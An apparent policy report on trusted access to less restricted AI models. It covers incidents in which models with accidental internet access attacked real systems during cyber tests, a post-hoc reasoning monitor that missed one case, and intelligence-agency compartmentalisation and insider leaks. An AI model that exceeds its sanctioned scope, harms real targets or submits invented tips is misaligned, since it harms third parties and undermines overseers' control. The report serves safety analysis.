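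No other layer of protection made up for the open connection. Anthropic and Irregular had not carefully checked every route to the internet before the tests began, nobody monitored these runs in real time, and the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

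In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. It revised this view in September after rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts and changing the evidence they were given. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. The configuration error gave the models access to real systems, but a model that stopped at the first sign of a real target would have done much less damage. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, so a similar mistake with a current model could still do serious harm.

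Anthropic also tested which safeguards would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and so would the live monitors that Anthropic has since built. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it judged from that reasoning that the targets were simulated. The less restricted variants lack cyber classifiers, so anyone running one needs another way to stop an attack in progress.

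The same fault affected other developers that relied on the same supplier. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that tests run by Irregular had also led to incidents with models from OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson for the firm attributed all three companies' cases to the same problem with the test environment and would not say whether other clients were affected. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that in OpenAI's case, models that had internet access by mistake broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the test.

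It is unclear whether anyone saw warning signs earlier. US Representative Greg Casar asked whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular had observed anomalous activity before 23 July, and complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. He also noted that a team at OpenAI had observed unauthorised communication by its models in late May, but nobody had escalated it.

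### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, discovered an incident of its own on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven different models. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later described Mythos 5's behaviour in the test as severe.

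Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the models' network access. Because the classifiers were also off, he was not at all surprised that the models attacked real targets.

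The exercise lacked monitoring that could have flagged or blocked the actions as they happened. The first unsanctioned action was on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not raise an alert until three days later. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. A configuration error also contributed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. However, models also exceeded the scope in some runs with the right instructions.

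### What vetting leaves unchecked

Irregular specialises in the security of AI models, and AISI is part of a government. Both would presumably pass any check of identity or professional standing a trusted access programme could run. Those checks help a developer judge who a user is and what the user intends, but they reveal much less about the user's computers and suppliers, or about the settings on a particular day.

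METR, another trusted evaluator, has also had ordinary security problems. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and spent a substantial amount of credit. The key gave access only to public models. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its network that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information and considers both near misses. If the stolen key had given access to an unreleased model, the theft would have caused a leak much like the one involving the contractors' API key.

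Asking organisations to confirm that their systems are secure only partly solves this problem. Applicants for Red Team Access, for example, attest that they limit outbound network traffic. Irregular could have signed such a statement about its test environment in good faith, because it did not know that the connection was open. Only testing the connection would have revealed the mistake.

### Whether testing errors matter for ordinary partners

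These incidents may be weak evidence about how vetted customers will fare, because cyber tests are unusual. Evaluators run them many thousands of times, and the tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Some of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

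This argument is fairly convincing for a bank that uses Mythos to look for flaws in its own code, but much less so for penetration testers, who often work on live networks. If a tester enters the wrong range of network addresses, the model could attack a stranger's computers while following its instructions.

Anthropic also treats the problem as extending beyond evaluators. In its August post, it acknowledged that partners with access to Mythos 5 run it without cyber safeguards too, and said it is developing companion practices for them.

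Later disclosures also went beyond cyber tests. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a report that Anthropic published on 9 October about less serious actions during evaluations and internal use. For example, Claude had exploited a flaw in a university's server and submitted an invented tip to a police department. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring was reliable. It did not say how many incidents it had found, and its review was still under way.

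This objection does not apply to the feedback-platform gap, because the contractors were doing routine work. The gap involved the same kind of switch that developers use to lift safeguards for approved customers, and a developer with more customers and tiers has more of these switches to set correctly.

It is much harder to judge how often ordinary partners will have incidents like those in the tests. Partners probably run fewer attacks than evaluators do, and their staff may supervise each one more closely. But penetration testers often need a connection to real systems, which Irregular's environment had only by mistake. Anthropic's searches mainly covered its own testing and training, so they do not show which of these differences matters more.

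## How intelligence agencies limit access to secrets

Intelligence agencies have worked for decades on the similar problem of giving many trusted people access to something dangerous without letting it spread. Their main method is compartmentalization, which means dividing secrets so that each cleared person sees only the part they need for their work. The US system is the easiest to study because the government publishes most of its rules.

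### Levels, need to know and compartments

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sorts classified information into three levels by the harm officials expect from disclosure. Disclosure could damage national security at the Confidential level, cause serious damage at the Secret level, and cause "exceptionally grave" damage at the Top Secret level.

A security clearance is an official decision that someone is eligible for information up to one of these levels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a clearance alone does not give anyone access to classified material. The executive order also requires the person to sign a nondisclosure agreement and to have a need to know, meaning that an official has determined that they require specific classified information for an authorised government task.

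Agencies further restrict access to their most vulnerable secrets. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes, and agencies hold it in separate access systems, for example one for intercepted communications and another for satellite images. Special access programmes similarly restrict information about particular projects, such as a new weapon. Only a few senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level are not enough. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review each programme every year.

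### One analyst's path

An analyst hired by a defence agency to study foreign missile tests from satellite images cannot apply for a security clearance herself. A federal agency has to sponsor her, according to the 2016 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*. Investigators check her background, and an official then decides whether she is eligible. For a category of positions that includes Top Secret ones, the whole process took about five months in the first half of 2026, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. This figure comes from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which is in charge of reforming federal vetting.

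With her clearance the analyst still can't see any satellite images. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5105.21-V3* (2012), a manual on SCI that the department last changed in 2020, sets out how she gets into the compartment:

1. A security officer interviews her, and a senior intelligence official confirms that she needs the information for her work.
2. She signs a nondisclosure statement that binds her for life. The agency keeps it for at least 70 years or until she dies.
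3. She receives a briefing, called an indoctrination, on what the compartment protects and how to find out whether a colleague also has access.
4. The security office records her admission in a central database. The entry is valid only while a security office claims her as its responsibility, which indicates that her need to know continues.

She works with the images in a secure room. The room must meet the uniform physical and technical requirements in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under the manual, she should ask for and pass on only what the work requires while inside the room. Rank or job title alone does not establish a need to know. For some of the most sensitive material, agencies also use a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with it.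 The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07-V3* (2015), on security in special access programmes, has a section on this rule.

People with access to secrets also have duties outside work. Under ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013), they must report close or suspicious contact with foreign nationals and usually need approval for private trips abroad. If an employee plans to marry or live with a foreign national, the security office checks the partner and weighs the risk against the value of the employee's work.

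Meanwhile, automated systems check public and government records about her. This process, called continuous vetting, has largely replaced the reinvestigations that cleared staff underwent every few years. Her agency's insider-threat programme monitors what she does on classified networks. According to a commentary on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, such programmes increasingly look for stress and personal problems as well as signs of espionage.

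When she moves to another job, the agency cancels her access to the compartment and debriefs her. It can take away her badge and her login, but she still remembers the images. From then on the agency relies mainly on her lifelong promise and the threat of prosecution.

### How many people hold clearances

ODNI's last published government-wide count of people eligible for access to classified information appears to be the one for 1 October 2019. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) put the number at 4,243,937, of whom 2,949,756 had access. The others were mainly people who might need access at short notice.

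More recent figures cover only the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. ClearanceJobs reports that about 5.5 million people in the department's data were eligible by early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, and that between 2.2 and 2.4 million had access in recent years. The underlying chart, in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), includes people who have left their jobs but remain eligible. It leaves out four large intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), so the number of people with access across the whole government is probably still close to three million. That number is more useful than the number eligible for judging the risk of leaks, because people without access have little to leak.

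Even these totals are uncertain. Agencies report their number of clearance holders to ODNI in two fields that should match. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared the fields for seven agencies and found that the two numbers differed at five of them (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

### Too much secrecy and too little

Official reviews have criticised the system both for keeping too many secrets and for sharing them too little. In 1997, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on government secrecy concluded that the government classified far too much. Officials who often see harmless papers marked as secret stop taking the marking seriously. The commission therefore expected that classifying less would better protect the important secrets.

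The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, described the harm caused by agencies not sharing information. The CIA learned in early 2000 that one of the future hijackers had a US visa, but nobody put him on a watchlist until August 2001. In its 2004 report, the commission objected that the "need to know" rule depends on someone being able to tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It wanted agencies to share much more by default.

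Current rules reflect that advice. Under the White House order, an agency may usually share another agency's classified information with people who qualify for it without asking the originating agency, unless that agency has marked the information as requiring its permission. The order also directs agency heads to make classified information as accessible as possible to those people.

Wider sharing also meant that one person could take much more. In 2010 one soldier copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents from networks that many people could use. President Obama responded in 2011 by ordering agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programmes.

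Model developers face the same trade-off. Broad classifiers push biologists with harmless work into trusted access programmes, and each admission adds another account that someone could steal or misuse. A more precise classifier would shrink the group that needs the less restricted variant, much as the Moynihan commission hoped that having fewer secrets would make them easier to keep. The 9/11 Commission's argument applies to defenders, because Anthropic could not have known in April which small utility or software project would most need Mythos. By October it was accepting applications from individuals.

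### Whether vetting and monitoring work

Little public evidence shows how well US vetting keeps out people who would betray secrets. GAO examined 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee the clearance process in 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. ODNI officials told GAO they used the data to assess progress only on timeliness. The government therefore knows roughly how quickly people get clearances but not how often it clears the wrong person. The share of applicants whom intelligence agencies reject is also secret; ODNI removed those percentages from the published copy of its 2019 report.

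Continuous vetting now covers nearly everyone with a clearance. Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025) reported that the main vetting agency had enrolled roughly four million clearance holders. This is better than a check every five years because agencies can learn about debts or arrests soon after they happen.

However, an alert helps only if someone follows it up. Between April and June 2026, the backlog of alerts that needed further investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late. These improvements depend on a computer system with a long history of trouble. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing (2024), one senator called the previous nine months of its development a disaster.

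Agencies have also been slow to introduce internal monitoring. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed changes that the NSA had promised after a contractor's large leak in 2013, and found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges on its systems or fully introduced the technology meant to oversee them. The NSA has more money, legal power and experience in this field than any AI developer, so a company that announces similar controls may well take years to make them work.

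### Documents and hosted models

The table compares the analyst's compartment with a less restricted variant that a vetted user reaches over the internet.

| | Sensitive compartmented information | Hosted less restricted variant |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the application | A government agency | The user or their employer |
| Time to a decision | About five months for the clearance, then admission to the compartment | Two days is Anthropic's target |
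| Place of use | Accredited secure rooms | Ordinary offices, with company-managed devices in Anthropic's two higher tiers |
| Checks after admission | Record checks, reports of foreign contacts and travel, network monitoring | Mainly monitoring of requests and answers |
| What each person can get | A limited set of facts | Answers to any question the remaining safeguards allow |
| What removal achieves | Ends access to new material | Ends use of the model |

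Revoking access works better for a hosted model than for secret information. Someone who photographs a secret report has all of it permanently, and its owner may never find out. An analyst who leaves a compartment still remembers its main contents. With a hosted model, the developer can limit how many requests an account may send and can close a stolen account, which leaves the thief with only the answers collected so far. A vetted user who loses access also keeps earlier answers but can no longer give the model new problems.

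The developer's request logs should also make it easier to work out what a leak exposed. An agency often has to guess which files a leaker read or remembered, but a developer can look up the exact answers an intruder received, as long as it still has the logs. Under Anthropic's 30-day limit on keeping logs of Mythos traffic, half the record of a two-month leak might be gone before anyone noticed the leak.

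An agency can list what is in a compartment and estimate, before any leak, how much damage its disclosure would do. Nobody can list everything a model could reveal, because it can produce exploits for software that did not exist when the developer approved the user. Need to know is also harder to apply to a model. Under the executive order, it refers to specific information, whereas a trusted access programme approves a kind of work, such as penetration testing, which covers an enormous number of possible questions.

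Another difference is that much of a model's dangerous help comes from combining public facts. US classification rules let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal something that they do not reveal separately. But officials classify particular compilations they have examined, and a model makes new ones on request.

### Users outside government

Most vetted users work at private companies, few of which have secure rooms or staff with clearances. Private companies can handle sensitive compartmented information (SCI) as government contractors, but only if the government certifies that the contract requires access and a government official approves each person's need to know. Under the White House order, anyone who sends classified information outside the executive branch must ensure that it gets equivalent protection there.

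AI developers lack the authority that intelligence agencies have, and depend on contracts and users' own attestations. An analyst who passes on secrets risks prison, whereas a vetted user who lends out a login risks losing the account and perhaps a lawsuit. US policy leaves this arrangement in place for now. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, summarised by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), sets up a voluntary framework for choosing trusted early-access partners and explicitly creates no mandatory licensing.

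The private programmes have the advantage of being smaller. Anthropic's Specialized Access would have about 5,000 users at full capacity, while the government has to monitor several hundred times as many people with access to secrets. A developer could check 5,000 people quite thoroughly, although the lower tiers and the contractors who work on its models would add many more.

### Whether a subject area is a compartment

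Anthropic and OpenAI give separate approvals for cybersecurity and biology, which resembles compartmentalization fairly closely at the point of admission. An organisation has to explain why it needs help with one subject, and approval for that subject does not give it access to the other. OpenAI also requires an administrator to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, which is somewhat like a need-to-know rule.

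The resemblance is much weaker once someone has been granted access. The analyst cannot read reports from human spies, because those files are in a separate access system that she cannot enter. But a penetration tester who uses Mythos sends requests to the same weights that could answer a question about biological viruses, and only a classifier and the model's refusal training prevent the model from answering. A jailbreak can get past both, and a wrong setting can turn the classifier off for everyone, as happened on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

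Subjects also overlap in ways that are hard to settle in advance. A request to find flaws in the software of a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes genetic material to order, belongs to both cybersecurity and biology. Agencies have borderline cases too, but an official can take time to decide on a document's markings before anyone else sees it. A classifier must sort every new request within moments, and its mistakes either block legitimate work or allow dangerous help.

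Lifting safeguards by subject is useful, but it is more like a permission setting on a single shared system. A true compartment would require a model that lacked the other dangerous abilities. Such a model is difficult to build because the same general skills in reasoning and programming help with many subjects. Without one, a developer should assume that a determined intruder in the cybersecurity tier might also get some help with biology.

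## What vetted insiders have leaked

People who passed the US government's vetting have leaked hacking tools, war reports and surveillance files. The hacking tools are the closest precedent for a leaked AI model, because anyone who has a copy can use it without the owner's help and pass it on. Leaked documents can also do serious harm, but they provide information rather than a working tool.

### The CIA's Vault 7 tools

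On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing material about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The material came from Joshua Schulte, who had written software for the CIA unit that breaks into foreign computers. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how he took it.

Schulte had fallen out with another developer, and in March 2016 the CIA moved him to a different branch. In April he used his administrator rights to regain access to a project he had lost in the move. Managers noticed, warned him, and ordered that all developers' administrator rights be transferred to another division. But Schulte had already secretly opened an administrator session on one server. On 20 April, after the other developers had left the office, he used that session to restore his rights. He copied the unit's entire archive of tools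 from the backups, returned the network to its earlier state, and deleted hundreds of log files. He then sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

The managers acted on the warning sign but missed the open session. A developer that closes a vetted user's account could make the same mistake by leaving an open session or a second access key active.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that users in the CIA unit it examined shared administrator passwords, that nothing effectively stopped them from copying files to removable drives, and that old data stayed available indefinitely. Most of the unit's sensitive tools were not in compartments, and the unit had no plans ready to limit the damage if they leaked. A redacted excerpt of the report became public after it was used as evidence in a court case, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions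 Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

Nobody monitored what users did on the network, so the CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks more than ten months later and could only estimate that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The task force wrote that if a hostile state had received the files and kept quiet, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". Yet the network had passed its security certification and met every agency requirement in force at the time.

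Accounts of the damage differ. The Justice Department put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars and said the leak had endangered its staff. Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) called the leaks largely inconsequential, since most were manuals for old tools. Both could be right, because the agency had to replace tools that its targets could now recognise, while outsiders got little they could run. They did get some source code, and in January 2023 the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 reported that someone had adapted one of the CIA's programs for new attacks.

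### The NSA tools and the Shadow Brokers

The NSA suffered a more harmful leak, and the public still does not know who was responsible. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered some of the agency's hacking tools for sale online. In April 2017 it published many more, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows.

Two large attacks followed within months. WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in May and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya spread worldwide on 27 June. It cost three victims alone nearly $1 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). One of them, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost critical systems for about a week and administrative systems for almost a month. The US government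 believes North Korea and Russia used the stolen tools in such attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up* (2019).

The leak was only one cause of these losses. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw EternalBlue exploited in March 2017, so many victims could have protected themselves. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords and first reached many of its victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The leak still gave WannaCry and NotPetya a very effective way to move between computers, and it came only weeks before WannaCry.

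It is unclear whether a vetted insider supplied the NSA hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers released. In *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools*, Schneier (2017) inferred that someone had stolen them in 2013 and kept quiet for three years, and guessed that Russia was behind it. Many people thought the thief had found them on a server outside the agency. In *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier, 2017), he also considered two other possible sources: a mole, and files taken by Harold Martin, an NSA contractor.

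Federal agents searched Hal Martin's home two weeks after the Shadow Brokers appeared. They found about 50 terabytes of material he had collected over two decades, some of it in an unlocked shed. Martin could probably have reached the files the group published, but the group kept posting while he was in custody. Prosecutors never charged him with passing anything on, and his lawyers described him as a compulsive hoarder. He got nine years in prison in 2019, and emptywheel's *Hal Martin Sentencing Leaves All Questions Unanswered* (2019) noted that his case left the Shadow Brokers unexplained.

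Martin's case is alarming even if he had nothing to do with the group. He took secrets home for about twenty years before the US government caught him. It may have found him only because he sent cryptic messages to researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, which reportedly told the government about them.

### The executive who sold exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells exploits to the US government and selected allies. Many are zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

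Williams first contacted the broker, Operation Zero, in April 2022 under a false name. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, which stops outside hackers but not employees. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) reports that Williams copied the code to a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. His contracts with the broker promised more than $4 million, including fees for keeping the exploits working after a sale.

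Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams, who had stolen it, had just become the company's general manager and oversaw the internal inquiry. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly gone online from an isolated device. Trenchant then fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denies taking anything. Williams was the person best placed to trace the theft because, according to Zetter's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, he had "super user" access, which let him see all the activity, logs and data on the network.

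He kept selling while the FBI investigated. In June 2025 he agreed to sell an eighth tool for $500,000, and he delivered it days before he met agents to discuss the thefts. They confronted him that August with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to seven years and three months. Prosecutors wanted him to repay $35 million, his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth. The court ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zetter reports in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were unclassified commercial products, that Williams had picked those least likely to cause harm, and that nobody had shown he knew they would reach the Russian government. The last point is a weak defence of his judgement,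 because the broker openly advertised the Russian government as a customer.

At least some of the stolen code was passed on. Williams recognised his own code being used by a South Korean broker but kept selling. The US Treasury, quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*, said Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits, may be a more serious leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces its use in 2025 from a customer of a surveillance company to suspected Russian spies targeting Ukrainians, and then to criminals in China who stole cryptocurrency. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it, according to a passage quoted in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026).

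Williams could have been the source, since he had access to all of Trenchant's products and his sales overlapped with Coruna's spread. But prosecutors have never publicly identified the tools he sold, and Google does not know how the kit changed hands, so the link is unproven. Nextgov/FCW's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) separates his admitted sales from the suspicions about Coruna. Whoever the source was, Coruna went from being used for targeted espionage to being used for mass theft in less than a year.

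### Leaks of documents

The 2010 leak by Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, prompted the US government's insider-threat programmes. Her work concerned Iraq, but she could also open reports on the war in Afghanistan and about 250,000 diplomatic cables from around the world. She copied the files early that year and sent them to WikiLeaks, hoping to start a public debate about the wars. Her supervisors had recorded outbursts and signs of instability but left her access in place.

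WikiLeaks published a video from Manning in April, but investigators identified her only after she confessed online to a hacker, who reported her. At her sentencing in 2013, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage could not name anyone killed because of the leak. The judge sentenced her to 35 years, but she served only about seven because President Obama commuted the sentence, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

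Edward Snowden worked for NSA contractors in Hawaii, part of that time as a systems administrator. In a 2016 report, the House Intelligence Committee concluded that he had begun copying files in bulk in mid-2012, about two weeks after a reprimand for arguing with managers. The committee put the total at roughly 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. Snowden said he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance. The journalist Barton Gellman, who received some of the files, has disputed several of the committee's claims about Snowden's past.

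The committee called the damage to national security tremendous, but the published version of its report leaves out most of the evidence. The leak also had a public benefit that the other cases mostly lack. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which Snowden had revealed, went beyond what Congress had authorised.

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From early 2022 he shared secrets, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. He seems to have wanted to impress and inform them. He had received a top-secret clearance even though police had earlier refused him a firearms licence over remarks he made at school.

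Teixeira's supervisors twice told him to stop looking into intelligence he did not need. In January 2023 a colleague again saw him viewing it. The Air Force's inspector general found that some members of the unit had deliberately withheld some of what they knew from security officials, and that a full report would probably have shortened the leak by several months. The unit had also given technical staff intelligence briefings that made the need-to-know rule less clear. Officials identified Teixeira only after the documents had spread to larger sites in April 2023. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

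The NSA's records were much more useful for identifying Reality Winner. The Justice Department's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* describes her as an Air Force veteran who returned to government work in February 2017 as an NSA contractor with a top-secret clearance. That May, she printed a report unrelated to her job, on Russian interference in the 2016 election, and mailed it to a news site. Journalists showed the government a copy to verify it. The NSA could see that only six people had printed the report, and the FBI arrested her within days. She received a 63-month prison sentence.

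The table gives the time from the first known theft to the owner's discovery of it, rather than dwell time, because thieves keep the files they copy.

| Case | Access, and whether it exceeded the job | Motive | Theft to discovery | Warning signs missed | How it came to light | Damage established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte, CIA | Administrator; restored rights he had lost | Revenge | Over ten months | Misuse of rights, noticed but not fully contained | Publication | Hundreds of millions of dollars in costs |
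| Shadow Brokers, NSA | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps three years | Unknown | Publication | Contributed to WannaCry and NotPetya |
| Martin, NSA contractor | Top-secret material; excess unclear | Hoarding, according to his lawyers | About 20 years | Unclear | Reported tip from Kaspersky | No proven disclosure |
| Williams, Trenchant | All activity, logs and data; need for this unclear | Money | Two and a half years | Lavish spending | Code in a foreign broker's hands | $10 million repayment to employers, plus resale of tools |
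| Manning, US Army | Files far beyond her work on Iraq | Public debate | About five months | Outbursts, instability | Publication, then a confession | No death traced to the leak |
| Snowden, NSA contractor | Administrator; files far beyond his job | Exposing surveillance | Nearly a year | Dispute with managers | Publication | Disputed; most evidence secret |
| Teixeira, Air National Guard | Network technician; read intelligence he did not need | Status among friends | Over a year | Two admonitions and a further sighting | Documents spread online | Secrets about Ukraine exposed; few details public |
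| Winner, NSA contractor | Could open reports outside her work | Informing the public | About three weeks | None clearly established | Journalists checked the document | One report exposed |

### Patterns and exceptions

The most consistent pattern is that the leakers had access to more than their jobs required. Schulte, Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and Winner all took material they did not need for their work at the time. Stricter access limits would have made most of these thefts much smaller, but would not have stopped every leak, since even an analyst with access only to reports on Iraq could have leaked those.

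Administrators caused several of the largest losses. They can copy whole archives, and they may also control the records that would expose them, as Schulte and Williams did. Their nearest counterparts in AI are developer employees who can access the weights or change the logging, rather than vetted customers.

Snowden, Martin and Winner worked for contractors and Williams ran one, while Schulte, Manning and Teixeira worked directly for the government. These cases cannot show that contractors leak more often than other staff, because contractors make up a large part of the cleared workforce.

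Supervisors had seen warning signs in most of the cases with detailed records. Hindsight makes those signs look stronger than they were, because many people quarrel with managers or have emotional outbursts and never leak anything. Schulte and Teixeira had given a clearer warning, since both had already broken rules about access. Williams had given his colleagues much less reason to worry. He had worked for Australian intelligence, and the company trusted him enough to put him in charge of the inquiry.

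The motives vary so much that a check for any one of them would miss most of these people. Williams acted mainly for money, though he earned more than $775,000 from Trenchant in 2024. His lawyer and family mentioned burnout and financial pressure, but he would probably have passed a credit check. Manning, Snowden and Winner believed they were serving the public. Schulte's anger grew out of a dispute at work, so no check before he was hired could have found it.

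The owner's routine monitoring did not reveal the theft in any of these cases. Publication revealed most of them. The exceptions are Williams and Martin, whom investigators found through other people, and Winner, whom the NSA identified before the article appeared. Her case suggests that good logs are very useful once someone knows what to look for. The CIA lacked such logs and could not establish even the size of its loss.

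### The leaks nobody sees

The known cases, like the known leaks of AI models, leave out anyone who escaped notice. Some spies went undetected for years before they were caught. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold the names of American agents to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. In a report that year, the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the CIA for failing to act on his drinking, poor work and sudden wealth, which had let him buy a house for $540,000 in cash.

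Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, with long breaks, from 1979 to 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer instead, much as Trenchant blamed the wrong employee. The FBI identified Hanssen after paying a Russian source for a file on the spy. Both men went undetected far longer than Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, whose material soon reached the public. The typical undiscovered leak may therefore look more like espionage than like the cases in the table.

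Studying only known leaks also distorts their apparent causes. Investigators who examine an organisation after a leak usually find shared passwords, excessive access and ignored complaints. Organisations with no known leak may have the same faults, but nobody publishes a report on them. The records are therefore better evidence of how a particular thief gained access than of which faults make leaks likely.

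### Secrets that held

Some compartments do seem to have worked, including one in the CIA unit that suffered the agency's worst breach. The hacking unit kept the final versions of its tools in a better-protected area called the Gold folder. The CIA task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because WikiLeaks was publishing older versions that were harder to use. The folder held several terabytes, so its size may have protected it as much as the access controls did. But comparing the folder with the stolen material is fairer than most such comparisons, because the network, staff and thief were the same.

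Larger secrets have also lasted. More than a thousand ordinary factory employees in Connecticut worked on the cameras for Hexagon, a US spy satellite that first flew in 1971. Many of them did not even tell their families until the government declassified the programme in 2011. However, each worker typically knew only part of the design.

A secret can stay hidden from the public even after an insider has leaked it to a foreign state. By early 1945, about 9,000 people were working at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, and its outstations. The public knew little about its success against German ciphers until 1974, and Germany did not discover it during the war. However, John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union, then Britain's ally.

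A secret can also lose its value without being leaked, because others may discover it independently. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997, but researchers in the United States had found the method independently and published it in 1976 and 1977.

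## Experiments on extracting prompts and unlocking models

Most of the leaks described so far depended on an insider or a stolen credential. A less restricted variant could also leak without either, if the public could make the ordinary version behave like it. How hard that is depends on what separates the two versions. In laboratory tests, researchers have extracted hidden instructions, opened password locks and removed refusals trained into a model's weights. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the public version holds up better, but the published tests used models far smaller than current products.

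### Extracting system prompts

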